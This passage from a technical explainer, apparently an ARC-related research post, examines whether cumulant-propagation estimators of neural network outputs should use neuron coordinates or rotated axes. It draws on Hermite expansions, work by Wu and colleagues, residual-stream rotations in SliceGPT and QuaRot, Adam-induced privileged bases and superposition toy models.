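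ICA still returns an answer in such cases, since Comon defined it as a minimisation, but that answer is only the least dependent set of axes (if there is a unique one), and the remaining cross-cumulants may be large. Several researchers have therefore asked how far they can weaken the independence assumption and still determine the axes from the data. *Non-Independent Components Analysis* (2022) replaces independence with the requirement that certain higher-order moments or cumulants be zero, and covers models in which the components share a common variance. Ribot and colleagues require only pairwise mean independence, which means that knowing one component does not change the expected value of another, though it may change its spread. This makes every cumulant of the form $\kappa(s_i, s_j, \dots, s_j)$ with $i \neq j$ zero. They prove that this condition is enough to determine the axes for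 sufficiently general distributions, and that dropping it for even one pair of components generally makes the axes impossible to determine. In their simulations, forcing full independence on data that lacked it could make the estimates worse.

"Sufficiently general" excludes some simple cases. The distribution with the switch is excluded because it meets the requirement in every rotation. The two sparse sources are also excluded. The expected value of $u$ is 0 whatever the value of $v$, so the axes $u$ and $v$ pass the test, as the source axes do. Ribot and colleagues show that fourth-order cumulants determine the axes only when the components' own fourth cumulants all differ, and here both are 17. Requiring full independence would have ruled out $u$ and $v$.

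The argument can still be long even when the axes can be determined. For 256 coordinates, pairwise mean independence sets 65,280 of the 183 million distinct fourth-order cumulants to zero and puts no restriction on the rest. An intermediate assumption leaves far fewer to list. *Cumulant Tensors in Partitioned Independent Component Analysis* studies sources that fall into blocks, with dependence allowed inside a block but not between blocks. If the 256 coordinates form 64 independent blocks of four, each block has 35 distinct fourth-order cumulants, for a total of 2,240. An argument could list all of those if the blocks are known.

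There may also be more sources than axes. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, expect this in neural networks because there are probably many more things an input can contain than neurons in a layer. No rotation can then give every source its own axis. According to *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (2024), it may still be possible to recover the direction in which each source enters the mixture, but not the values of the sources.

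## Why do working propagation algorithms use neurons as coordinates?

The estimator needs good axes for one layer's activations, but it also has to propagate its statistics through the next activation function, which has a simple form only in neuron coordinates.

### The activation function after a rotation

Let $z$ be the vector of pre-activations, the numbers that enter the activation function, and let $u = Rz$ be the same vector in rotated coordinates. To apply $\phi$, we have to rotate back to the neurons, apply it there and rotate again:

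$$v = R\,\phi(R^\top u), \qquad v_i = \sum_a R_{ia}\,\phi\Big(\sum_j R_{ja}u_j\Big).$$

In neuron coordinates each output depends on one input. In rotated coordinates every output generally depends on every input. Take two ReLU neurons and let $u_1 = (z_1+z_2)/\sqrt2$ and $u_2 = (z_1-z_2)/\sqrt2$. Working through the cases gives

$$v_1 = \tfrac12\big(u_1 + \max(|u_1|,|u_2|)\big), \qquad v_2 = \tfrac12\big(u_2 \pm \min(|u_1|,|u_2|)\big),$$

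where the sign is that of $u_1u_2$. With more neurons it gets much worse. If $\phi$ simply squares its input, a layer of 256 neurons computes 256 squares. After a typical rotation, the same layer becomes a set of quadratic polynomials with about 2.8 million distinct coefficients.

This affects how many statistics the estimator must use. The mean of $\phi(z_a)$ depends only on the distribution of $z_a$. If that distribution is close to Gaussian, 256 means and 256 variances are enough to estimate the 256 output means. In rotated coordinates, the variance of neuron $a$ is $\sum_{i,j}R_{ia}R_{ja}\,\mathrm{Cov}(u_i,u_j)$, which uses all 32,896 distinct entries of the covariance matrix. The principal axes are an exception, since the covariances between them are zero and 256 eigenvalues are enough. But the estimator still has to convert the eigenvalues into neuron variances before applying $\phi$,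 and the outputs will generally be correlated along those axes again.

For a network with one hidden layer, Gaussian inputs and no activation function on its output, neuron coordinates make the estimate of the average output exact. The pre-activations are weighted sums of Gaussian variables, so they are Gaussian too. Each hidden neuron's average output is then a one-dimensional integral, and the output weights combine these averages into the network's average output.

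An algorithm could still use rotated axes between activation functions, provided that it returns to neuron coordinates each time it applies $\phi$. This is practical because rotating a covariance matrix takes on the order of $n^3$ operations, about as many as passing it through a weight matrix.

### Covariances after an activation function

Wright, Nakahira and Moura (2024), in *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks*, worked out what happens to a covariance when a function acts on each coordinate separately. They assume that the pre-activations are jointly Gaussian. For a ReLU neuron with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the average output is

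$$\mathbb{E}[\phi(z)] = \mu\,\Phi(\mu/\sigma) + \sigma\,\Phi'(\mu/\sigma),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function and $\Phi'$ its density. Researchers have known this formula since the 1990s. The covariance between two outputs is harder, and earlier methods used approximations designed for particular activation functions.

The general solution uses Hermite polynomials, which begin $\mathrm{He}_0 = 1$, $\mathrm{He}_1 = x$, $\mathrm{He}_2 = x^2 - 1$ and $\mathrm{He}_3 = x^3 - 3x$. If $x$ is standard normal, the product of any two different ones averages to zero. A Hermite expansion writes the activation function as a sum of these polynomials, scaled to the neuron's own mean and variance:

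$$\phi(z) = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\frac{1}{k!}\,\hat\phi_k\,\sigma^k\,\mathrm{He}_k\!\Big(\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}\Big).$$

The coefficient $\hat\phi_k$ is the $k$-th derivative of $\mathbb{E}[\phi(z)]$ with respect to $\mu$. For ReLU, when $z$ has mean 0 and variance 1, the first four coefficients are 0.399, 0.5, 0.399 and 0. Unlike a Taylor series, this expansion works for a function with a kink, and truncating it at degree $n$ gives the degree-$n$ polynomial with the smallest mean squared error.

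Now take two standard normal variables $x$ and $y$ with correlation $\rho$. The average of $\mathrm{He}_j(x)\,\mathrm{He}_k(y)$ is $k!\,\rho^k$ if $j = k$ and zero otherwise. When we multiply the expansions of two neurons, only terms of equal degree remain:

$$\mathrm{Cov}\big(\phi(z_i),\phi(z_j)\big) = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{k!}\,\hat\phi_{k,i}\,\hat\phi_{k,j}\,\mathrm{Cov}(z_i,z_j)^k.$$

The covariance between two neurons after the activation function depends on their covariance before it, but not on their relation to the rest of the layer. If two Gaussian neurons are uncorrelated before the activation function, they are uncorrelated afterwards.

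For two ReLU neurons whose inputs have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.5, the first term gives an output covariance of $0.5 \times 0.5^2 = 0.125$, while the exact value is 0.1453. The difference, 0.0203, is the largest first-order error Wright and colleagues found at this correlation for any pair of means between $-5$ and 5. With four terms, their largest error was below 0.0004, compared with 0.116 for an earlier approximation designed for ReLU.

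Passing the means and covariances through each weight matrix and then through this formula gives a complete algorithm. On random networks with four and eight layers, Wright and colleagues measured the output variance by sampling and found that it was on average within 2 percent of the calculated value. For a convolutional network trained to recognise handwritten digits, the average discrepancy was below 1 percent for every output. In that test, each input was a single image plus Gaussian noise, so the result shows how well the method describes the network near one image, but not across the whole range of digits.

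The theorem doesn't cover functions that combine coordinates. Softmax, for example, turns scores into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. One can still calculate the statistics of the scores before the softmax. The theorem also doesn't cover pooling layers, which combine neighbouring activations, so Wright and colleagues replaced them with convolutions in the digit network.

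### Cumulant propagation, step by step

Wu and colleagues' algorithm extends this to higher orders. The user chooses a maximum order $K$, and the algorithm estimates every cumulant up to that order at each layer. It starts from the input distribution, whose covariance matrix is $I$ and whose other cumulants are all zero.

The linear step applies the transformation law for cumulants to the weight matrix, and introduces no error of its own.

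The activation step is more complicated. To find a joint cumulant of several output neurons, we expand each neuron's activation function in Hermite polynomials and choose one degree from each expansion. A neuron whose chosen term has degree 3 contributes three copies of its pre-activation. We then divide all the copies into groups and multiply the input cumulants, one for each group. The output cumulant is the sum over all choices of degrees and all groupings that connect the neurons. We exclude groupings that contain a single copy on its own or a pair from the same neuron, because the Hermite coefficients already account for each neuron's mean and variance. If the pre-activations are jointly Gaussian, every remaining group is a pair, and for two output neurons the sum reduces to Wright and colleagues' formula.

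This sum has infinitely many terms for ReLU, so the algorithm has to truncate it. Which terms it can safely drop depends on the sizes of the cumulants.

### Why neurons are nearly uncorrelated in a random network

Suppose the weights are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance $2/n$, the usual starting point for training ReLU networks. In the first layer,

$$\mathrm{Var}(z_i) = \sum_a W_{ia}^2, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(z_i,z_j) = \sum_a W_{ia}W_{ja}.$$

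The variance is a sum of $n$ positive terms with average size $2/n$, so it is close to 2. The terms in the covariance have random signs and mostly cancel, leaving a typical size of $2/\sqrt n$. At width 256, the typical covariance is 0.125 and the correlation is about 1/16. Later layers have different constants but the same dependence on $n$.

Wu and colleagues proved bounds of this kind at every order for polynomial activation functions. The bounds depend on whether the same neuron appears more than once. The table shows how the typical size of pre-activation cumulants scales with width, up to constant factors. The neurons $i$, $j$, $k$ and $l$ are distinct.

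| Cumulant | Typical size | At $n = 256$ |
|---|---|---|
| $\kappa(z_i,z_i)$ | $1$ | 1 |
| $\kappa(z_i,z_j)$ | $n^{-1/2}$ | 1/16 |
| any third-order cumulant | $n^{-1}$ | 1/256 |
| $\kappa(z_i,z_i,z_j,z_j)$ | $n^{-1}$ | 1/256 |
| $\kappa(z_i,z_j,z_k,z_l)$ | $n^{-3/2}$ | 1/4,096 |

Keeping only the first term of the expansion works well for the covariance of two different neurons. If they have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 1/16, the first term of the covariance formula is 0.0156 and the second is 0.0003. For the variance of one neuron ($i = j$), the correlation is 1 at any network width, so the first term is always 0.25, which is 27 percent below the true variance of 0.341.

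### Power cumulants and the extra trace

The remedy is to calculate the repeated cases another way. Since $\mathrm{Var}(\phi(z)) = \mathbb{E}[\phi(z)^2] - \mathbb{E}[\phi(z)]^2$, and both terms are one-dimensional integrals, the algorithm can evaluate them directly for each neuron. At order two, each activation step consists of three operations:

$$\mu_i \leftarrow \mathbb{E}[\phi(z_i)], \qquad \sigma_{ii} \leftarrow \mathbb{E}[\phi(z_i)^2] - \mathbb{E}[\phi(z_i)]^2, \qquad \sigma_{ij} \leftarrow \hat\phi_{1,i}\,\hat\phi_{1,j}\,\sigma_{ij} \quad (i \neq j).$$

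The expectations are computed as if each $z_i$ were Gaussian. For example, a first-layer ReLU neuron with mean 0 and variance 2 has output mean 0.564 and variance 0.68. Its coefficient $\hat\phi_1$ is 0.5, so a covariance of 0.125 between two such neurons becomes $0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.125 \approx 0.031$.

At higher orders the algorithm uses power cumulants, which are joint cumulants of powers of different neurons' outputs. Write $x_i = \phi(z_i)$. An ordinary third-order cumulant in which neuron $i$ appears twice is

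$$\kappa(x_i,x_i,x_j) = \kappa(x_i^2,x_j) - 2\,\kappa(x_i)\,\kappa(x_i,x_j).$$

Every cumulant on the right-hand side involves each neuron at most once. The algorithm expands both $\phi$ and $\phi^2$ in Hermite polynomials, calculates the cumulants on the right, and combines them to get the one on the left. The large terms from repeating a neuron are now part of the Hermite coefficients, so cutting off the sum no longer loses them.

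There is a second adjustment for odd $K$. Suppose $K = 3$, and the goal is a mean squared error proportional to $1/n^3$. Fourth-order cumulants with four different neurons have squares of about that size, so ignoring them is fine. But the paired ones, $\kappa(z_i,z_i,z_j,z_j)$, have squares of order $1/n^2$, which is too large. Instead of tracking them all, the algorithm keeps one number, the full trace

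$$\sum_{i,j}\kappa(x_i,x_i,x_j,x_j).$$

One number is enough because the next weight matrix is random. For example, when $K = 1$, the algorithm tracks only the means and the average variance $\bar\sigma^2$ of a layer, and estimates the variance of each neuron in the next layer as $\bar\sigma^2\sum_a W_{ia}^2$. Differences between individual neurons' variances largely average out in the sum.

### Which of these quantities depend on the basis

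The full trace does not depend on the choice of axes. For the two sparse sources with fourth cumulant 17, the trace is $17 + 17 = 34$ along the source axes. After the 45-degree rotation it is $8.5 + 8.5 + 2 \times 8.5$, which is also 34.

Wu and colleagues divide each table of cumulants into parts that rotations never mix. For a covariance matrix, these are a multiple of the identity, which contains the average variance, and a remainder with trace zero. They regard this as the natural division for the linear step because random Gaussian weights have no preferred direction, meaning that $WQ$ has the same distribution as $W$ for any rotation $Q$. For the activation step, the algorithm regroups the table entries according to which neurons are repeated, calculates the power cumulants, and then converts back to the parts that rotations don't mix. Power cumulants depend on the basis because the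 square of a rotated coordinate mixes the products of many neurons.

In these networks, the neurons are special because of the activation function. Wu and colleagues did not test a version that stays in rotated coordinates, so we have to infer how it would perform. Keeping only the first Hermite term replaces $\phi$ with a linear function for each neuron, which we can do equally well in any basis. For jointly Gaussian pre-activations, most of the resulting error in the covariance matrix is missing variance in each neuron. This error is a diagonal matrix in neuron coordinates, which we can compute with one-dimensional integrals. A method that stayed in rotated coordinates would need another way to compute it.

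### A shorter description of a full table

Neuron coordinates also provide a way to compress the third-order table, although few of its entries are zero. Wu and colleagues write it as a sum of products of three vectors,

$$\kappa(x_i,x_j,x_k) = \sum_{m=1}^{J}A_{im}B_{jm}C_{km},$$

averaged over the different orderings of $i$, $j$ and $k$. Passing this through a weight matrix only requires replacing $A$, $B$ and $C$ with $WA$, $WB$ and $WC$. If $J$ is proportional to $n$, that takes on the order of $n^3$ operations instead of $n^4$.

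Each activation step adds just $6n$ new products to the sum, because most of the new dependence comes from pairs of neurons and the activation function only rescales each neuron's entries in the existing products. A rotation would change the entries of $A$, $B$ and $C$ but not the number of products, so the table has a compact description in every basis. Counting large cross-cumulants would not reveal this, because hardly any entry in the table is exactly zero.

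However, the list keeps growing, so the running time increases with the square of the depth. For four hidden layers of width 256, the factorised method needs about a fifth as many operations as the basic one at order three, based on the main terms in the published operation counts. In a sufficiently deep network, it needs more operations than the basic method.

### How accurate the method is

Wu and colleagues proved that, for networks of width $n$ with polynomial activation functions and a fixed number of layers, the factorised algorithm reaches a mean squared error of order $\varepsilon^2$ in time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$, provided that $\varepsilon^2$ is at most of order $1/n^2$. Sampling takes longer by a factor proportional to $n$.

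The experiments used ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256, 2 to 12 hidden layers, and $K$ from 1 to 4. Each setting was run with five sets of random weights, and the estimates were compared with averages over about 17 billion sampled inputs. As predicted, the mean squared error fell roughly as $1/n^K$ once the networks were wide enough.

At width 256, the factorised methods outperformed sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers, and by a factor of 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling at $K = 4$. Quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads its inputs more evenly than random draws, improved on ordinary sampling by at most a factor of about 10.

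These factors compare the number of arithmetic operations. For networks with two hidden layers, the method still beat sampling in actual running time, but generally by a smaller factor, partly because the code was not optimised. Results were similar for networks with GELU and tanh activations.

The algorithm's main weakness is depth. Wu and colleagues conjecture that its error is at most proportional to $(L/n)^K$, where $L$ is the number of hidden layers, and their measurements roughly agree. Sampling error does not grow with depth. In narrow networks, especially deep ones, tracking higher orders can make the estimate worse. This fits the table of sizes, where the typical correlation at width 16 is already about 1/4, so the terms that the algorithm drops are not very small.

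To check that the two adjustments were necessary, they ran the algorithm without power cumulants or the extra trace. The error levelled off as width increased, and the method could no longer compete with sampling. The ablated algorithm still used neuron coordinates and tracked cumulants up to the same order, so choosing neurons isn't enough. The algorithm also has to treat repeated neurons separately.

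Higher orders helped most with rare events. In one experiment, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a function that returns 1 when its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output was a small probability. The third-order algorithm estimated probabilities around 1 in 570,000 with a relative error below 30 percent, using about as much arithmetic as 5,695 samples would need. Fitting a Gaussian to the mean and variance of the final function's input did worse, mainly because it ignores the third and higher cumulants.

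All of this depends on the weights being random. In a trained network, ARC expects particular higher-order cumulants to become much more important.

### Where a transformer allows rotation

In an MLP, every layer of activations comes straight out of an activation function. A transformer, the type of network used in language models, also has a place where activations have no such connection to particular axes. For each token (a word or piece of a word), it maintains a vector called the residual stream. Attention blocks, which move information between tokens, and MLP blocks take turns reading this vector through a weight matrix and adding their output to it:

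$$x \leftarrow x + W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x).$$

Here $\sigma$ stands for whatever nonlinear operation the block performs. Now rotate the stream to $\tilde x = Qx$, and change the weights to $\tilde W_{\text{in}} = W_{\text{in}}Q^\top$ and $\tilde W_{\text{out}} = QW_{\text{out}}$. Then

$$\tilde x + \tilde W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(\tilde W_{\text{in}}\tilde x) = Q\big(x + W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x)\big).$$

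The neurons inside the block keep their axes when the stream outside gets new ones. The nonlinear operation receives the same inputs as before, because $\tilde W_{\text{in}}\tilde x = W_{\text{in}}x$. As *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the operation therefore doesn't need to commute with rotations.

Transformers also normalise the stream between blocks. RMSNorm, a common method, divides the vector by its length (up to a constant), and a rotation doesn't change that length. LayerNorm first subtracts the average of the coordinates, which singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal. In *SliceGPT*, Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) showed how to move this subtraction, along with any rescaling of individual coordinates, into the neighbouring weights. They then proved that one can rotate the whole stream without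 changing the model's output, as long as the same rotation applies to the embeddings that create the stream, every layer and the final output matrix. *ARO* (2026), a paper on training algorithms, treats this coupling as a symmetry of the entire network.

A heuristic argument about a transformer could therefore choose its own axes for the residual stream without complicating the nonlinear steps, but it could not do the same for the MLP neurons. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) met this limit in practice when rotating activations both in the stream and inside the MLP blocks. It builds the first rotation into the weights in advance. Inside the MLP blocks, it has to insert an extra rotation after the activation function, which the model computes each time it runs, and then cancel it in the next weight matrix.

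Attention blocks also allow some freedom in the choice of basis. Within each attention head, one matrix produces the "value" vectors and another is applied to their weighted average over tokens, so the two matrices can absorb a rotation of these vectors. In many models, the weights can't absorb a rotation in the same way for the query and key vectors, which determine which tokens attend to which, because each token's position is encoded after the weights are applied and before the vectors are compared. Ashkboos and colleagues had to rotate those vectors while the model was running.

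### Different rotations for different purposes

SliceGPT uses this freedom to make models smaller. Ashkboos and colleagues first planned to use a single rotation for the whole network, but found that the activations at different blocks were not aligned. So they computed separate principal axes for each block from sample text and deleted the axes with the smallest eigenvalues. Because the stream now changes coordinates between blocks, they had to add a matrix to convert one block's axes to the next's.

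Cutting the largest Llama 2 model by 25 percent in this way raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 3.32 to 4.60. For the 66-billion-parameter OPT model, the increase was only from 9.33 to 9.68. Deleting the smallest columns or rows without rotating first raised perplexity into the thousands after just a few deletions. The original and rotated networks compute the same function, but deleting coordinates has very different effects in the two bases. The choice of basis matters in the same way for an estimator that drops entries of a covariance matrix.

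This supports using principal axes for the residual stream's covariances, with a separate set for each block. It is much weaker evidence about higher orders, because a good perplexity score shows that the deleted directions mattered little but doesn't show that the remaining ones are independent.

QuaRot has the opposite aim, which is to make the coordinates similar in size. It stores weights and activations as 4-bit numbers, which works badly when a few coordinates are much larger than the rest. Ashkboos and colleagues use a Hadamard matrix with random signs, whose entries all have the same magnitude, to spread each large value across all the coordinates. Their 4-bit version of the largest Llama 2 model had a perplexity at most 0.47 higher than the original's. For a heuristic argument, it would usually be better to concentrate the dependence in a few entries that can be listed.

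Later methods adapt the rotation to other goals. *DFRot* (2024) refines it to handle tokens with exceptionally large activations. *ProcrustesGPT* (2025) searches for rotations that make the weight matrices easiest to compress, while *La RoSA* (2025) uses a different rotation in each layer to make activations sparse. These rotations all leave the model's output unchanged, so we can't choose between them based on the function the network computes. A heuristic argument needs its own criterion, such as how many cumulants it has to track.

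### Training still favours some axes

Tim Dettmers found that in trained transformers, a few coordinates of the residual stream take values up to 20 times larger than any other. We would not expect this if the residual stream had no natural axes. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) investigated why such outliers line up with the coordinate axes.

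They studied a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates in its residual stream. A typical layer had between 20 and 60 coordinates that exceeded 6 in absolute value somewhere in the test text. To avoid relying on a threshold, they also measured kurtosis, the fourth central moment divided by the squared variance. They computed it across the 1,280 coordinates of each token, then averaged over many tokens. If the model stored its features in random directions, the kurtosis should be about 3, as for a Gaussian variable. It was far higher, but fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

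This kurtosis compares different coordinates on the same input, whereas the fourth cumulants in a heuristic argument describe how coordinates vary together across inputs. High kurtosis shows that the axes are special in some way, but the coordinates could still be strongly dependent on one another.

Elhage and colleagues then tested possible causes of the outliers. Replacing LayerNorm with a version that treats all directions alike did not remove them, and if anything made the tails heavier. They also considered limited numerical precision, since computers lose accuracy when they add numbers of very different sizes, but rotating the finished model changed its test loss very little. They then trained two new models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the blocks. When all blocks shared the same rotation, the outliers disappeared from the stream but remained in the coordinates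 that the blocks used for their computations. When every read and write had its own rotation, only slight traces of the outliers were left. Both models performed essentially as well as the original.

The remaining possible cause was Adam, a widely used training algorithm that scales each weight's update by a running average of its own squared gradients. This makes Adam's updates depend on the choice of axes. Plain gradient descent doesn't have this dependence, because if we rotate the parameters, the gradient and the update rotate with them. Adam's first step moves every weight with a nonzero gradient by essentially the same amount, so for a gradient of $(3, 4)$ the step is parallel to $(1, 1)$. If we rotate the axes so that one of them lies along the gradient, the gradient becomes $(5, 0)$ and Adam's step is parallel to it, which is $(3, 4)$ in the original coordinates.

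Elhage and colleagues did not consider it proven that Adam causes the special axes. A follow-up on LessWrong, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, argues more firmly that it does. It describes an experiment in which one rotates a network's parameters, trains the network and then reverses the rotation. Stochastic gradient descent produces the same model as it would without the rotation, but Adam produces a different one. Caples, who co-wrote the post, expects that the axes would persist if training switched from Adam to stochastic gradient descent, because nothing in stochastic gradient descent would remove them.

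An activation function acts on the MLP neurons every time the network runs, so an estimator has to use their coordinates at that step. If Adam is responsible for the special axes of the residual stream, those axes are instead a by-product of training, and the models with independent rotations learned equally well with almost no such axes. Using the original residual coordinates in an estimator would therefore require some other reason to expect few or simple correlations there.

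## What goes wrong with neuron coordinates once a network is trained?

Training selects weights that work well together, so the high-order cross-cumulants that an estimator can ignore in a random network may become important.

### A trained output layer

The simplest trained network that ARC has studied has a single, very wide hidden layer. It has $n_0$ standard normal inputs, $n_1$ hidden neurons and one output:

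$$M(x) = \psi\big(f(x)\big), \qquad f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n_1} v_i\,\phi(w_i\cdot x).$$

Here $\psi$ is a final activation function. The first-layer weights $w_i$ are random and fixed. For every choice of the output weights $v_i$, the estimator has to do at least as well as sampling, on average over the random first layer. In an extended version of the problem, stochastic gradient descent trains the output weights to fit a target function. Another algorithm then has to read the full record of that training and write the estimator's advice in linear time.

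The transformation law gives the cumulants of $f$ in terms of the hidden neurons:

$$\kappa_k(f) = \sum_{i_1,\dots,i_k} v_{i_1}\cdots v_{i_k}\;\kappa\big(\phi(w_{i_1}\cdot x),\dots,\phi(w_{i_k}\cdot x)\big).$$

This sum has $n_1^k$ terms. Most of them cancel when the output weights are random, but chosen weights can make them add up, as the small covariances did in the layer of 10,000 neurons. This can happen at any order, so ARC does not expect cumulant propagation to work here.

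With enough hidden neurons and a suitable activation function, the output weights can bring $f$ close to almost any function of the input. Suppose $f$ is 10 on 0.5 percent of inputs, $-10$ on another 0.5 percent, and 0 on the rest. It has mean 0 and variance 1, but its fourth cumulant is 97 and its sixth is 8,530. If $\psi$ is ReLU, the true average output is $0.005 \times 10 = 0.05$. An estimator that uses only the mean and variance of $f$ treats it as Gaussian and returns 0.40. Tracking more orders makes the estimate worse, at least up to order six. The odd-order terms of the Hermite expansion are zero, but including the fourth-order term changes the estimate to $-1.21$, which is impossible for a ReLU output, and also including the sixth-order term changes it to about 13.

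### Describing the function by its inputs

ARC's alternative stops using the hidden neurons as coordinates and describes $f$ as a high-degree polynomial in the inputs. In the Hermite basis, the degree-$d$ coefficients form a tensor, a table with $d$ indices that each run over the $n_0$ inputs. From the Hermite expansion of a single neuron, the entries are

$$T^{(d)}_{a_1\cdots a_d} = \sum_{i=1}^{n_1} v_i\,\hat\phi_{d,i}\,w_{i,a_1}\cdots w_{i,a_d}.$$

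The cumulants of $f$ are sums of contractions of these tensors. To contract two tensors, we set an index of one equal to an index of the other and add up over its values. For example, suppose $f$ has only a linear part with coefficients $a_i$ and a quadratic part with coefficients $B_{ij}$:

$$f(x) = \sum_i a_ix_i + \tfrac12\sum_{i,j}B_{ij}(x_ix_j - \delta_{ij}),$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. Its variance and third cumulant are

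$$\kappa_2 = \sum_i a_i^2 + \tfrac12\sum_{i,j}B_{ij}^2, \qquad \kappa_3 = \sum_{i,j,k}B_{ij}B_{jk}B_{ki} + 3\sum_{i,j}a_iB_{ij}a_j.$$

Higher-degree tensors can be joined in many more ways, so the sum is generally infinite. But the hidden neurons no longer appear in the sum, however many there are.

ARC proposes giving the estimator these tensors as advice. The advice may contain about as many numbers as there are trained weights, here $n_1$. With 10 inputs and a million hidden neurons, the tensors up to degree five have 111,111 entries in total, so they fit. ARC found that all the necessary tensors fit as long as the estimator is compared with sampling that uses fewer than $n_1$ samples. It also believes that an algorithm can learn them alongside gradient descent. This seems plausible because the tensors are linear in $v$, so each training step changes them by a sum of the same form.

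By late 2025, ARC had not finished the other half of the problem, which is adding up the contractions. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, there is enough time to add them by brute force. For layers that are large but not enormous, ARC was looking for faster ways to contract the tensors and for a way to skip contractions that hardly matter. A contraction can contribute substantially only if every tensor in it has a large operator norm, which measures how much the tensor can magnify its inputs. The algorithm could therefore abandon a contraction as soon as it reached a tensor with a small norm. ARC thought the finished algorithm might still be slower than sampling in practice, because it would probably be complicated. The last step is to compute an average output from the exact cumulants, and the rare-output example shows that the first few cumulants may not be enough.

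In May 2026, ARC described methods for a related set of problems, estimating averages of random products, such as the fraction of inputs that satisfy a random logical formula. These problems have no learned parameters, so the estimator needs no advice. In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) reported estimators that beat sampling by a logarithmic factor on two problems closer to this one: contracting random tensors and, even in the worst case, computing the covariance of the output after a series of linear operators. The linear problem allows arbitrary weights but leaves out activation functions. They had conjectured that such a speedup is always possible, but an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample. ARC's weaker conjecture, that some mechanistic estimator can always at least match sampling, does not depend on the speedup.

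### Structure and randomness in the weights

The Hermite tensors suit a network whose first layer is still random. When every layer has been trained, Wu and colleagues suggest splitting the weights into a structured part, which training has selected for low loss, and a random part. They borrow the idea from what the mathematician Terence Tao calls the dichotomy between structure and randomness.

Here is a small case. Let a layer of width 256 have the weight matrix

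$$W = G + ab^\top,$$

where the entries of $G$ are random with variance $2/n$, $b$ is a unit vector, and every entry of $a$ is 0.5. The structured part adds $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ to the covariance of every pair of pre-activations, apart from smaller cross terms. This is twice the typical covariance that the random part produces. It affects all 32,640 pairs, but we can describe it with the 512 entries of $a$ and $b$. An estimator could treat $s = b\cdot x$ as a separate variable. For any fixed value of $s$, the remaining variation in the layer comes from the random matrix, so the estimator could apply cumulant propagation as before and then average over $s$. Wu and colleagues leave the details of such a method to future work. They expect that finding the structured part will usually require access to the training history.

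ARC describes a similar idea, in which the advice is a more structured distribution of weights from which the trained weights look like a random draw. This distribution would be a compressed description of the network. Intuitively, any structure strong enough to make an estimator inaccurate should also allow a shorter description of the weights. ARC does not think this works exactly as stated, because a network might begin by computing a one-way function of its weights (one that is easy to compute but hard to reverse). The structure to compress might then be in the function's output rather than in the weights.

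In all these proposals, the advice has to be updated as the network trains. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, describes the hoped-for sequence: detect structure as training adds it, convert it into advice, estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure, and train the model to reduce that estimate. Paul Christiano, who has returned to lead ARC, thinks it very likely that good explanations exist, but in *Returning to ARC* (2026) he gives less than even odds that one can be found without much more effort than training the network takes. If his doubt is right, a short list of important correlations might exist but be too hard to find in practice.

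### Three features in two dimensions

One well-known hypothesis about what training puts into the weights is superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied it in a network small enough to inspect completely. The input is a list of $n$ features, each of which is usually zero and otherwise lies between 0 and 1. The network has to pass them through $m < n$ dimensions and then rebuild them:

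$$h = Wx, \qquad \hat x = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

When features were often active, the trained network represented only the $m$ most important ones, in perpendicular directions. When features were rarely active, it represented more than $m$ of them, in overlapping directions. An active feature then produces a false signal for the features it overlaps with, but the ReLU removes negative signals, and rare features are seldom active together.

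Consider three independent features $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$, each equal to 1 on 5 percent of inputs and 0 otherwise. Store them in two dimensions, in directions 120 degrees apart:

$$h_1 = s_1 - \tfrac12(s_2+s_3), \qquad h_2 = \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}(s_2 - s_3).$$

Each feature has variance 0.0475 and third cumulant 0.0428. Therefore

$$\mathrm{Cov}(h_1,h_2) = -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{4}\big(\mathrm{Var}(s_2) - \mathrm{Var}(s_3)\big) = 0, \qquad \kappa(h_1,h_2,h_2) = -\tfrac34 \times 0.0428 = -0.032.$$

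The coordinates are uncorrelated but dependent. If $h_2$ is not zero, then either $s_2$ or $s_3$ is active, which lowers $h_1$ by a half. After scaling both coordinates to variance 1, the third-order cross-cumulant $\kappa(h_1, h_2, h_2)$ is $-1.69$. The covariance is zero only because the features are equally common. If $s_2$ were active 10 percent of the time, the correlation would be $-0.20$.

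Rotating the axes doesn't help, because in the symmetric case, at every angle, three quarters of the total squared size of the third-order cumulants is in cross-cumulants. The features have three third-order cumulants and no cross-cumulants, but using them as coordinates means three coordinates for a two-dimensional space.

This arrangement would fail if $h_1$ and $h_2$ were the pre-activations of two ReLU neurons. When only $s_3$ is active, both values are negative, so both outputs are zero, just as they are when nothing is active. The neurons could represent $s_3$ by activating together instead:

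$$x_1 = s_1 + s_3, \qquad x_2 = s_2 + s_3.$$

Now their covariance is $\mathrm{Var}(s_3) = 0.0475$, which gives a correlation of 0.5, and $\kappa(x_1,x_1,x_2)$ is 0.0428. In a larger layer, one feature that contributes to 100 neurons affects 4,950 covariances and 161,700 third-order cross-cumulants between distinct neurons. The main argument for using features as coordinates is that all of these come from a single quantity.

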